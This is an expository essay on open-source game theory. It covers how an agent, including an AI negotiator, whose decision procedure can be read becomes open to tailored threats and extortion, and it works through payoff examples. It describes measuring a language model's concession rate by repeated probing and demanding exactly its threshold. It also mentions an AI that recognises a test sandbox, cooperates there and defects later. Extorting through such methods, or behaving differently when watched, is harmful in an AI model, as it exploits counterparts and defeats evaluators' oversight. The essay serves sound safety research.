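# Readable decision procedures as a surface for exploitation and extortion

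## What it means for others to read how an agent decides

A readable decision procedure is a rule for choosing actions that another agent can inspect or run. The agent following the rule may be a trading program, an AI model that negotiates for a company, or an institution with written rules. Classical game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, mostly assumes that players can't inspect each other's procedures and must form expectations about each other instead. But other agents can inspect or run a program if someone publishes, leaks or copies it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use the name open-source game theory for the study of agents that read each other's procedures, including companies that read each other's bylaws.

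Reading another agent's decision procedure can help an agent cooperate only with partners who will cooperate in return. It can also help an extortionist learn how much her victim will give up. Anyone who designs or assesses a readable agent needs to know which of the two gains more, and that depends first of all on what they can read.

### What a reader can predict

Source code reveals the most about how an agent decides. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare. If the code is short, a reader can trace how the agent would answer any input, including inputs the agent has never received.

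However, an agent can read another's code and still fail to predict its decision. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a set number of characters, that its opponent will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Programs that tried to analyze the code did so badly that the top three finishers were ones that ignored it and played at random.

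Weights, the learned numbers that determine what a neural network does, are harder to read. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network. But anyone who has the weights can run the network, so a threatener could try a thousand wordings of a demand in private and send the one that worked. The language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) are easier to follow because they play by writing Python programs for each other to read.

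Some readers can run a copy of the agent but cannot inspect its internals, as with a model behind a paid interface. They see how it responds to the inputs they try and have to guess the rest. If the agent uses private randomness, meaning chance draws whose results others cannot see in advance, even a perfect copy reveals only the odds. Many readers know less than this. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, consider agents that know little more than that they come from the same model family. They represent what one agent knows about another as a probability distribution over the programs the other might be running. When the reader sees everything, the distribution contains a single program.

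Someone who reads a leaked prompt, the written instructions an operator gives a language model, learns what the operator wanted, but what the model does also depends on how it interprets those instructions. In Glass's game, each player submits a strategy in plain language, and a language model reads two of these documents and decides whether one player shares a sum with the other or keeps it all. Players don't have to write matching code, but the model sometimes misreads a document. The player who wrote it can then lose a lot, because with Glass's payoffs, receiving a share is worth about five times what it costs to give one.

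A published policy usually contains the least detail. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, Oesterheld compares "We don't negotiate with terrorists" to something in a country's source code. A reader of that line knows roughly what to expect, but not what the government will count as negotiating, or whether ministers will keep to the line when hostages' lives depend on it. Code, weights and prompts raise a similar doubt, because unless the reader can check that the version she has is the one that runs, she may have learned only what somebody wants her to believe.

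Readability can also be one-way. If an auctioneer publishes the algorithm that picks the winner, bidders can read how the auctioneer decides without having to disclose anything about themselves. Readability is mutual when each agent can read the other's procedure, and theorists devised program games for this case.

### Program games

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version Oesterheld gives on AXRP, each of two players either adds 1 to her own payoff (defects) or adds 3 to the other's (cooperates). Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 4 and the other gets 0. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Defecting is the best response to both cooperation (4 against 3) and defection (1 against 0), so two players who choose independently both defect and get 1 each.

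In a program game, each player submits a program instead of picking an action directly. Each program receives the text of the other player's program as input and then outputs an action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing only her own. Tennenholtz gives a short example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the texts differ and the opposing program defects. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Comparing texts and punishing any difference also supports many other outcomes, some of them very lopsided.

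The device works because a submitted program is a commitment, meaning that it binds the player's later actions in a way others can verify. A player who had only promised to cooperate with a like-minded partner would do better to defect when the time came, but submitting the program removes that option.

Comparing texts is brittle, however, because an extra space is enough to make two programs that would otherwise cooperate defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) therefore uses proof instead of comparison. Its program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that two such programs cooperate. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation. Its program cooperates outright with some small probability, and otherwise simulates the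 other program and copies its action. The small chance of cooperating outright prevents two such programs from simulating each other endlessly.

All these programs are conditional cooperators, agents that cooperate only if they find that the other will cooperate too. There is some evidence that they do better when they can see more. In experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread at the expense of others. We can learn little about extortion from this, because a player in that game can harm the other only by defecting and loses nothing by doing so, whereas extortionists usually rely on harm they would rather not inflict.

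### Threats, offers and warnings

A threat is a conditional announcement of harm that the threatener would not otherwise do and would lose something by doing. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses much the same test for AI negotiators, requiring that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in the threatened action. For example, suppose a threatener demands 40 from a target. If the target refuses, she will make it lose 50 and lose 20 herself.

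| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| She makes the threat and the target concedes | 40 | −40 |
| She makes the threat, the target refuses and she carries it out | −20 | −50 |

A concession moves 40 from one party to the other. Carrying out the threat destroys 70 and benefits nobody.

Suppose the target refuses. The threatener can now do the damage and lose 20, or walk away and be back at 0. She would rather walk away, and a target that knows this has no reason to concede. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, saw the distinctive feature of such threats as the threatener's lack of incentive to carry them out, before the event or after, so she must find some way to bind herself. Schelling illustrates binding with a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays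 more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Once the threatener has bound herself, the target's best response is to concede, since losing 40 is better than losing 50. But if the target has already bound itself to refuse, and the threatener can see this, her best response is to make no threat, since 0 is better than −20. The two cases have the same payoffs and differ only in which side's behaviour is already fixed when the other chooses.

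Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain something the target would not otherwise give. An Alignment Forum post, *Extortion and trade negotiations*, breaks it down into a few comparisons, and the example satisfies all of them:

- Concession is the threatener's best outcome.
- Concession leaves the target worse off than if she had made no threat (−40 against 0).
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the threatener than walking away or never having started (−20 against 0).
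- The target is worse off if she carries out the threat than if she had never appeared (−50 against 0).

The last of these separates extortion from hard bargaining. A shopkeeper who asks 40 for a coat also threatens to keep it, but a customer who refuses is no worse off than before. An agent should therefore want others to be able to read that it never pays extortionists, but it gains nothing from being known as a customer who never buys.

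A warning, like a threat, announces harm, but the speaker would have her own reasons to carry it out. Schelling's examples are fighting back if attacked and cutting one's price if a competitor does. Suppose harming the target earned the threatener 20 instead of costing her 20. She would then do it whether or not she had a demand to make. The target's default outcome would be −50, so her demand for 40 to spare it would become an offer that left it 10 better off. Negotiators therefore have good reason to pretend that the harm is beyond their control, and the post lists some familiar ways of doing so, such as a general saying he cannot be sure of controlling his army once it arrives.

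Deterrence uses an announcement of harm to stop someone from acting. Sometimes the announcement is only a warning, but announcing massive retaliation against a small encroachment is a threat in the full sense, because the retaliator would not want to carry it out. The lecture notes *Credible commitments* compare a deterrent threat to a tripwire, which one side sets up and then leaves in place, with no time limit. A deterred party keeps what it has if it does nothing, whereas the target in the example above loses 50.

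All of these distinctions depend on what would have happened without the demand, and people disagree about that. The post gives the case of a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. If he followed them to get the pictures, it is plainly blackmail. If they wandered into a shot of something else, he could say that he is charging for the favour of suppressing it. A photographer who happens to work where such couples meet is also hard to classify. An agent whose rule is to refuse extortion and accept trade needs a way to decide such cases, and a threatener who can read how it decides them can present her demand as a trade.

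### What a readable agent is exposed to

Someone assessing a readable agent has three dangers to check, and the most direct is the tailored threat. An extortionist ordinarily has to guess how much her target will give up. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a study of military threats, compares states to poker players, who see their own hand but not the others'. A state that knew its adversary's resolve could demand the amount that maximised its gain. In a readable agent, a threatener can find this information in the concession rule, the part of the procedure that determines when, or with what probability, the agent gives in. A deterministic rule has a concession threshold, where the agent switches from refusing to giving in. If the target in the example concedes whenever the demand is smaller than the threatened harm, a threatener who has read the rule will ask for 49 instead of 40.

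Someone who can read an agent's decision procedure can also search for inputs that its designer never considered and that make the agent give way. On AXRP, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked the opponent's code for simple features, such as a particular word. As he remembers it, the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. An agent that abandons a firm policy when it meets a certain phrase can be exploited in the same way.

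Finally, a rival may commit first. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding. Whoever says them first wins, unless the parties bargain by post and their letters cross, which leaves both stuck with incompatible positions. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, expects that powerful AIs might make such commitments by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions, and warns that several parties could lock in incompatible demands. An agent that always gives the best response to whatever it faces is especially exposed, because a rival who has read that rule can commit before the talks begin, knowing the agent will adapt.

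## Working out who gains when one agent can read another

Whether an agent gains or loses by being readable depends on the interaction, so a designer should classify the interaction before deciding how much others may read. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) offers a model for doing this. One player, the simulator, can pay a fixed cost to run a copy of the other, learn exactly what it will do, and play her best response. She can also choose to act without simulating, and the other player never finds out which she did. The simulator's information is perfect, unlike the noisy information about each other's plans that players can buy in Solan and Yariv's earlier *Games with Espionage*.

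If reading the other agent takes little effort, two calculations give a first answer about who gains. The first is what each agent gets if neither can see the other's choice. The second is what each gets if the readable agent chooses first and the reader sees that choice and best-responds. Economists call the second arrangement a Stackelberg game, and the agent that chooses first is the leader. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if someone paid the reader to simulate the other agent, the reader would always do so, and the simulated agent would become the leader.

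The table shows the results of both calculations for four games from their paper. Each pair lists the reader's payoff first and the readable agent's second.

| Game | No reading | Free reading | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game (thousands of dollars) | 0, 0 | 25, 25 | Both |
| Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 | The reader |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | The readable agent |
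| Joint project with a password | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | Neither |

A designer who can write down the payoffs can work out who gains in her own case, though this may be hard for large games. Kovařík and colleagues show that there is probably no fast general method for deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both sides as all the old ones. But if simulation takes few resources and the payoffs contain no exact coincidences, the time needed to find every equilibrium grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table.

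### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. She is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to defect, which means pretending to malfunction while it siphons off all $150,000. Alice can also walk out. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

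| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it, and trusts it only if it will cooperate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble does better by defecting whenever Alice trusts the AI, so Alice walks out and nobody earns anything. Bobble makes the last row available by sharing part of the AI's source code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it would do.

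An outcome where Alice always checks and Bobble always cooperates is unstable, because Alice could save $7,000 by trusting the AI blindly, and Bobble would then do better to defect. In equilibrium both randomise, each with odds that leave the other with nothing to gain by switching.

Let d be the probability that the AI defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice gets 25(1 − d) − 100d on average if she trusts the AI blindly and 25(1 − d) − 7 if she simulates it. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so the AI defects 7% of the time. A simulation saves Alice $100,000 whenever the AI would have defected, so at that rate it saves her $7,000 on average, which is what the programmer charges.

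Bobble earns $25,000 from cooperating, whether or not Alice checks. Defecting earns it $150,000 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she checks. If she checks with probability s, the two choices have the same expected payoff when, in thousands of dollars, 150(1 − s) = 25, which gives s = 5/6. Bobble therefore earns $25,000 on average, and Alice earns 25 × 0.93 − 7, or $16,250. Both would have earned nothing without the simulation.

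The old outcome is still possible. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, a check finds a cooperative AI too rarely to be worthwhile (25 × 0.28 = 7), so Alice walks out without checking. Bobble then gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to change. Sharing the code lets them cooperate only if each expects the other to.

The value of information from simulation is how much more the reader would get on average by always knowing the other agent's action in advance than by making her best choice without knowing it. In the trust game it is 100d as long as d is below 20%. Above that, Alice would walk out if she couldn't check, and the value falls. It peaks at 20, so she would never pay more than $20,000 for a check. Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever a reader looks only sometimes, the value of information equals the cost of looking. She would always look if the value were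 higher and never look if it were lower.

Once a check is cheap enough for Alice to use at all, Bobble gains nothing from making it cheaper. Suppose the price falls from $7,000 to $1,000. The AI now defects only 1% of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. But she still checks 5/6 of the time, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs, and Bobble still earns $25,000. A company in Bobble's position may therefore put less work into making its AI easy to audit than its customers would like.

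The same result holds in every game where both players would do better with the readable agent as leader than in any equilibrium without reading, provided that two conditions are met. The reader must give up little enough to simulate the agent, and when the reader has several best responses, the agent must do equally well under each. The result also depends on the reader learning what the agent will actually do. In a similar trust game, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, found that simulation no longer helps if it reveals only the probabilities with which the agent randomises.

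Alice must also be able to learn something from the check about the AI that will handle her money. Bobble could give her fake code, or change the code afterwards. The AI might also recognise the sandbox, cooperate there and defect later. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that evaluators have to allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically about them.

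Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. They prove that if both players can do this, pure program equilibria, in which nobody randomises over programs, can support exactly the outcomes of the pure equilibria of the game without reading. In their example, others know an agent only from its answers to a set of test inputs, so it can do anything on every other input. In the trust game, Alice would go back to walking out. A designer who hopes to gain trust by making an agent readable should therefore first ask whether the agent could behave differently without the reader noticing.

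### Games in which somebody loses

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the readable agent pays the reader 1, and otherwise the reader pays the agent 1. A reader who has to guess is right one time in ten and loses 0.8 per round on average. If she can run the agent first, she wins every round.

This game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In every zero-sum game, however much simulating would reduce the reader's payoff, having the option leaves her at least as well off as she would be without it, and the readable agent does no better. An agent in a zero-sum game therefore has no reason to let its opponent predict it. Extortion is different because carrying out a threat leaves both the threatener and the target worse off. Both want to avoid that, so the target may gain by being readable.

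The commitment game shows how. The reader chooses a row, the readable agent chooses a column, and the reader's payoff comes first.

| | Agent plays L | Agent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Reader plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Reader plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither player can read the other. Whichever row the reader picks, the agent gets 1 more from L than from R. The reader can work this out, so she expects L and plays D. She gets 2 and the agent gets 1.

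Now suppose the reader looks before she chooses. If she sees L, she still plays D, and the agent gets 1. If she sees R, her best response is U, and the agent gets 2. The agent therefore plays R, which would be a mistake if the reader couldn't see it, and her payoff falls from 2 to 1.

The reader loses even though looking is free and optional. Once the agent expects her to look, it plays R, and against R she can do no better than U. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) explains more generally that in a game where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first move hurts the second player. She would be better off if she could prove that she hadn't looked. The original outcome survives as a second equilibrium and disappears only if someone pays her to look.

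In the fourth game, one player proposes a startup to another. If they go ahead, each makes 100. The second player then puts her share in an account protected by a four-letter password, and the first can try to guess it. A correct guess raises his payoff to 200 and leaves her with −10, while a wrong one sends him to jail, at −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation he doesn't try, and both keep their 100. If he can cheaply simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money. She expects this, so she turns the startup down. Both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

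How much a reader can learn also matters. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) studies players who pay for a chance of seeing the opponent's move. In one of its games, a small chance helps the player who buys it, but past a certain point the opponent switches to a safer move to avoid exploitation, and both end up worse off. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer also construct a game in which the players can profit only if simulation is neither free nor prohibitively expensive. Either player can refuse to play, and the deal would be unfair to the reader if she never simulated the agent and unfair to the agent if she always did.

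### Adapting and unmoved agents

In all four games, the readable agent has fixed what it will do before the reader acts. Many agents instead observe or predict the other side's action, then choose the best response. This difference can matter more than how readable the agent is.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both go straight, they crash, which is the worst result for both. Suppose one driver is a readable agent that always best-responds. A rival who has read this fixes her wheel straight ahead, the agent swerves, and she gets 3. If the agent instead goes straight whatever anyone does, a rival who reads this has to swerve to avoid a crash, and the agent gets 3. Both agents are equally readable, but others can control what the first one does, while the second has in effect committed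 itself.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer reach the same conclusion about Chicken and about games involving threats. These games generally have three equilibria. Each side is favoured by one of them, and in the third both randomise and do worse. If someone pays the reader to look, the only equilibrium left is the one that favours the readable agent. Whether that is bad for the reader depends on which of the three the players would otherwise have played.

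An agent can respond to others and still be unmoved in this sense. A conditional cooperator, for example, acts differently with different partners but cooperates on the same terms with all of them. The worry is an agent that accepts worse terms when another agent refuses to compromise.

Agents that adapt by learning have the same weakness. A no-regret learner is an algorithm that, over many rounds, does about as well as if it had played the best single action every round. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can get almost as much per round from any such learner as she would get as leader, even if she doesn't know which algorithm it uses. She plays the leader's strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response she wants is strictly the best one for the learner. Every other response gives the learner a lower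 payoff, so the share of rounds in which it chooses one must shrink toward zero.

The opponent can gain more if she knows more about the algorithm. Several common algorithms nearly always choose an action whose record so far is among the best. She can then mostly predict the learner's next move from each action's total payoff so far, and her own play changes those totals. Deng and colleagues show that in some games where the learner has three or more actions, she can use this to get strictly more than a leader would. A designer can prevent that by choosing an algorithm with a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret. Such an algorithm does about as well as any fixed action would have, both overall and within each set of rounds in which it took the same action. The opponent can then get as much as a leader would, but no more. Her position is weaker against several learners. *Playing against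 no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which she gets less than a leader would.

Language models can be steered in a similar way. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents, both built on a small open model, to play repeated games. One agent updated its weights after every 20-round episode and treated its opponent as part of the environment. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for changing how the first agent learned. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended at 1 point each per round, but the shaper got 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The shaper cooperated a lot at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a while at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then withdrew most of its remaining cooperation. In Chicken, the shaper got 2.98 and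 its opponent 1.01.

The shaper saw only a record of its opponent's moves, never its weights, so an agent that adapts is vulnerable to steering even by those who cannot read it. But steering can help the agent being steered. In the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by coordinating but each has a safer option, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and its opponent both averaged 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested a single small model on games with two moves. Their opponents adapted by retraining, whereas a deployed model with fixed weights would have to be steered within a conversation.

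Staying unmoved helps an agent only if others can see that it is unmoved. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in how the second player observes the first player's move can remove the advantage of moving first. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that a small cost of observing can do the same in many standard games. This happens in the commitment game because a reader who is sure that the agent will play R has no reason to pay to look, and if she doesn't look, the agent does better with L.

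The advantage can survive if both sides randomise. If looking lowers the reader's payoff by 0.1, the commitment game has an equilibrium in which the reader looks half the time and the agent plays R 95% of the time. The agent still averages 2, and the reader gets 0.95. But an agent that relies on this needs a reader who expects to find R and still sometimes accepts the 0.1 loss to check. A designer who wants others to know that an agent will not budge should make that part of it as clear and as easy to read as possible.

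### A reader who makes threats

In the model, the agent who reads the other always gives her best response to what she has learned. She never does harm that would leave her worse off, so she makes no threats of her own. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that this assumption narrows what their results apply to, and it is a serious gap for analyzing extortion.

Suppose that the reader in the commitment game can bind herself in advance to play D if she sees R. Playing D would lower her payoff from 1 to 0 and the agent's from 2 to 0. If the agent adapts to her commitment, it plays L, because L gives it 1 and R would give it 0. Her payoff then returns to 2, and the agent loses everything it gained by being readable. If the agent plays R regardless, she has to carry out her threat, and both get 0.

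The same is true of the threatener who demands 40. If she best-responds to what she reads, she leaves alone any target that always refuses. But she may have committed, before reading anything, to threaten every target and punish every refusal. She then carries out the punishment even after reading that this target always refuses, and the target loses 50. A designer who finds that an agent would gain from being read has shown this only for readers who are still free to walk away.

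## Estimating how much a threat can extract from a readable target

How much a threatener can extract from a target depends on how likely the target is to pay each amount she might demand. If the target's concession rule is readable, she can find these probabilities in it. She earns nothing from a target that never pays, even if she punishes every refusal.

### The threatener's expected gain

Let d be the demand, q the probability that the target concedes, and c what it costs the threatener to carry out her threat. With probability q she receives d. Otherwise she carries out the threat and loses c. Her expected gain is

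q·d − (1 − q)·c

A threatener can expect to gain from a threat when q, the probability that the target concedes, is above c/(c + d), where d is the amount she demands and c is what she would lose by punishing a refusal. If she demands 40 and would lose 20, she needs the target to concede more than a third of the time. The formula assumes that she has bound herself to carry out the threat.

If the target expects the threatener to carry out the threat with probability p, it loses p·h on average by refusing, where h is the harm, so it does better to meet any demand smaller than that. For a demand of 40 and a harm of 50, meeting the demand and refusing are equally bad when p is 80%. The economist Daniel Ellsberg used thresholds of this kind to analyse nuclear deterrence. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he defined the Soviet Union's "critical risk" as the probability of an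 American attack at which waiting and striking first would look equally good to Soviet leaders.

In a 1959 lecture, published in 1968 as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg lists four ways a threatener can make her threat plausible. She can bind herself to carry it out, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational herself. Ellsberg concludes that successful blackmail is an art because it depends on subjective estimates of payoffs and risks. A threatener who can read the target's estimates needs less of this skill.

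Anyone who can run a language model can estimate its q, even though nobody wrote that number into the model. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* does this by putting each of 101 threat scenarios to a model 20 times and counting the concessions. The scenarios have adjustable figures for the demand and the cost of the threat, so a threatener could use the same method to measure how q falls as the demand rises. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points if the true probability is 50%.

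### What she gains by reading the threshold

Under a deterministic rule, q is 1 for every demand up to the concession threshold and 0 above it. A threatener who has read the threshold demands exactly that amount. The target concedes, so the threatener does not risk having to carry out the threat.

To see how much this is worth to the threatener, suppose a target pays any demand up to the harm it faces and refuses anything larger. The harm is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and carrying out the threat costs her 20. She knows all of this, but at first she doesn't know how large the harm would be for this particular target.

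The target pays a demand of d if the harm is at least d, so q = 1 − d/100. Her expected gain is

(1 − d/100)·d − (d/100)·20 = 0.8d − d²/100

This peaks at d = 40, where the target pays 60% of the time and she gains 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 20, or 16. The target's payments average 24. In the other 40% of cases it refuses and suffers a harm between 0 and 40, which adds 8 to its average loss, for a total of 32.

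Now suppose she can read the harm. She demands exactly that much each time, and the target always pays.

| | Harm hidden | Harm readable |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 40 | Equal to the harm (50 on average) |
| Chance that the target pays | 60% | 100% |
| Threatener's average gain | 16 | 50 |
| Target's average loss | 32 | 50 |
| Average waste from failed threats | 16 | 0 |

The threatener gains 34 by reading the harm. Of this, 18 comes from the target, who loses 50 instead of 32. The other 16 is what failed threats used to destroy, half of it hers and half the target's. Their combined total rises by that 16, but the threatener keeps all of it.

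In this example, being readable increases losses only for targets facing a harm of more than 40, so they account for all of the extra 18. A target facing a harm of 90 pays 90 if it is readable and 40 if it is not. A target facing a harm of 30 loses 30 either way, because it pays 30 if it is readable and otherwise refuses and suffers the harm.

Readability also removes a protection the target may not know it has. When the harm is hidden, the threatener's best demand is (100 − c)/2, so she asks for less if carrying out the threat would cost her more. If c is 60 instead of 20, she demands 20, gains 4 on average, and costs the target 18 on average. If c is 100, she makes no threat. But if she can read the harm and can still bind herself, she collects 50 on average at any of these costs, because she never has to carry out the threat.

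She doesn't need to know the exact harm. Suppose she learns only which fifth of the range it falls in. If it is between 60 and 80, asking for 60 is safe, and the chance of getting more isn't worth the risk of a refusal. The same reasoning applies to every other band except the lowest, where she makes no threat. Her average gain is 40, compared with 16 if she knows nothing about the harm and 50 if she knows it exactly. A summary of the rule or a few leaked figures may be almost as useful to her as the code.

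The saving on failed threats also depends on her making threats whether or not she can read the harm. Suppose preparing any threat costs her 20. If the harm is hidden, she can expect to get back only 16, so she threatens no one. If she can read the harm before she prepares, she threatens every target whose harm is above 20. On average, she then gains 32 after expenses, and the target loses 48 instead of nothing.

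### What the same threat is worth in bargaining

A target that meets any demand up to the size of the threatened harm can be made to give up everything it would save by avoiding that harm. Two parties who bargained over the same threat might settle on much less. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends an earlier theory of bargaining to situations in which threats matter. Each player first declares what she will do if the talks fail. The players then reach an agreement and divide what they gain compared with carrying out those threats. This assumes a cooperative game, which *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., 1994) describes as one where players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats.

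*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives a simple way to find Nash's solution when two players can pay each other. It uses the largest total payoff the two can reach together and how far ahead of the second player the first can finish if each tries only to beat the other. Nash's solution divides the total so that their payoffs differ by that lead.

If the threatener carried out the threat that does 50 of harm and costs 20, the threatener would end at −20 and the target at −50, a difference of 30. The largest total the players can reach is 0, when nobody does any harm. Payoffs that add up to 0 and keep the difference of 30 are 15 for the threatener and −15 for the target, so the target pays 15. A threatener who faced the readable threshold would have taken 50.

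If the harm again ranges from 0 to 100, Nash's solution gives the threatener 16 on average. She gets the same amount when the harm is hidden, but here the target loses only 16 instead of 32, because nobody carries out a threat. Both players know the harm in this case, so a target can reveal how much it has to lose without having to give up all of it. It gives up everything only if its rule concedes everything. However, Nash's solution assumes that both sides can commit themselves, and a target that cannot commit may do worse than 15.

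Even 15 is a loss, since the target would have kept everything if nobody could make binding threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that Nash's solution with threats can leave a player worse off than an equilibrium of the game without bargaining.

A threatener who bargains gets less when carrying out her threat would hurt her more, unlike one who reads the target's threshold. Kohlberg and Neyman consider a regulator whose approval a large number of people need before they can produce anything. The power to refuse is worth about 25% of their total output. This falls to about 6% if the regulator expects a punishment equal to half of the lost output for refusing without a valid reason.

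### How much harm she needs to prepare

A threatener has to choose the size of the threat as well as the demand. Schelling points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that you have to carry out a promise when it succeeds, but a threat only when it fails. If I promise you more than I needed to and you comply, I have to hand over the excess. If I threaten you with a grenade when tear gas would have been enough, and you comply, I lose nothing by having made the larger threat, provided the two weapons are equally expensive to buy.

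When bigger threats cost more to prepare, a threatener saves money by knowing how much harm she must threaten for the target's rule to make it pay. Suppose she demands 40, and the target pays only if the threatened harm is at least some multiple of the demand. Each unit of harm costs her half a unit to prepare, whether or not she carries out the threat, and carrying it out after a refusal costs another 20.

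If she knows only that the multiple is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, she can be sure of payment only by preparing a harm of 80. That would cost 40, as much as she stands to get. Preparing less would save money, but the added risk of refusal would cost her more on average, so she makes no threat. If she reads that the multiple is 1.25, she prepares a harm of 50, spends 25 and keeps 15.

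If harm were much easier to prepare, the threatener would make the threat whether she had read the target's rule or had to guess it. She would prepare 50 if she had read the rule and 80, to be safe, if she had to guess, so the target would face less danger if she had read it.

Threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as a message that never arrives. Schelling shows that a threatener who allows for this may do better with a fractional threat, which commits her only to a chance of doing harm. Suppose the target has 40 to give, her only weapon would do 500 of harm, she would lose 200 by using it, and one threat in ten fails whatever she does. If she commits to using the weapon after every refusal, her expected gain is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200, or 16.

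But if the target compares the demand with the average harm it would suffer by refusing, an 8% chance of punishment is enough, since 8% of 500 is 40. The threatener's expected gain is then 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 0.08 × 200, or 34.4. Schelling's expression for this gain has the same form as q·d − (1 − q)·c, with c multiplied by the chance that she punishes a refusal. A threatener who had to guess what chance was enough might set it too low, and the target would refuse, or too high, and she would lose more when the threat failed.

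A threatener who has read the target's decision rule still has to worry about accidents. Schelling gives the example of a guard dog, which may bite people who aren't trespassing. Since a threat can be carried out by accident even when the target would have complied, the threatener has a reason to keep it small, however little it took to prepare.

In preliminary experiments for *Implementing surrogate goals*, even strong language models often conceded to threats that carried no harm, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions against this. A threatener facing a model that concedes this way wouldn't need to find anything the model's owner cares about. The experiments used models such as GPT-4, now several generations old, so an assessor should repeat the check on the agent at hand.

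### Other influences on the amount

Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists many conditions that make extortion easier or harder. In its main example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. By the formula above, the threat is profitable on average only if Bob pays more than a third of the time. If she has read that he will pay any demand up to his loss, she can ask for the whole $10,000.

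Baumann then gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it in retaliation, carrying out her threat costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. If Alice has to guess whether he will pay, her $1,000 demand is now worthwhile only if the chance is at least 71%. But if she has read that he always pays demands up to the amount he would lose, the button doesn't protect him, and she can demand $11,000 if he is able to borrow, because refusing would now cost him another $1,000.

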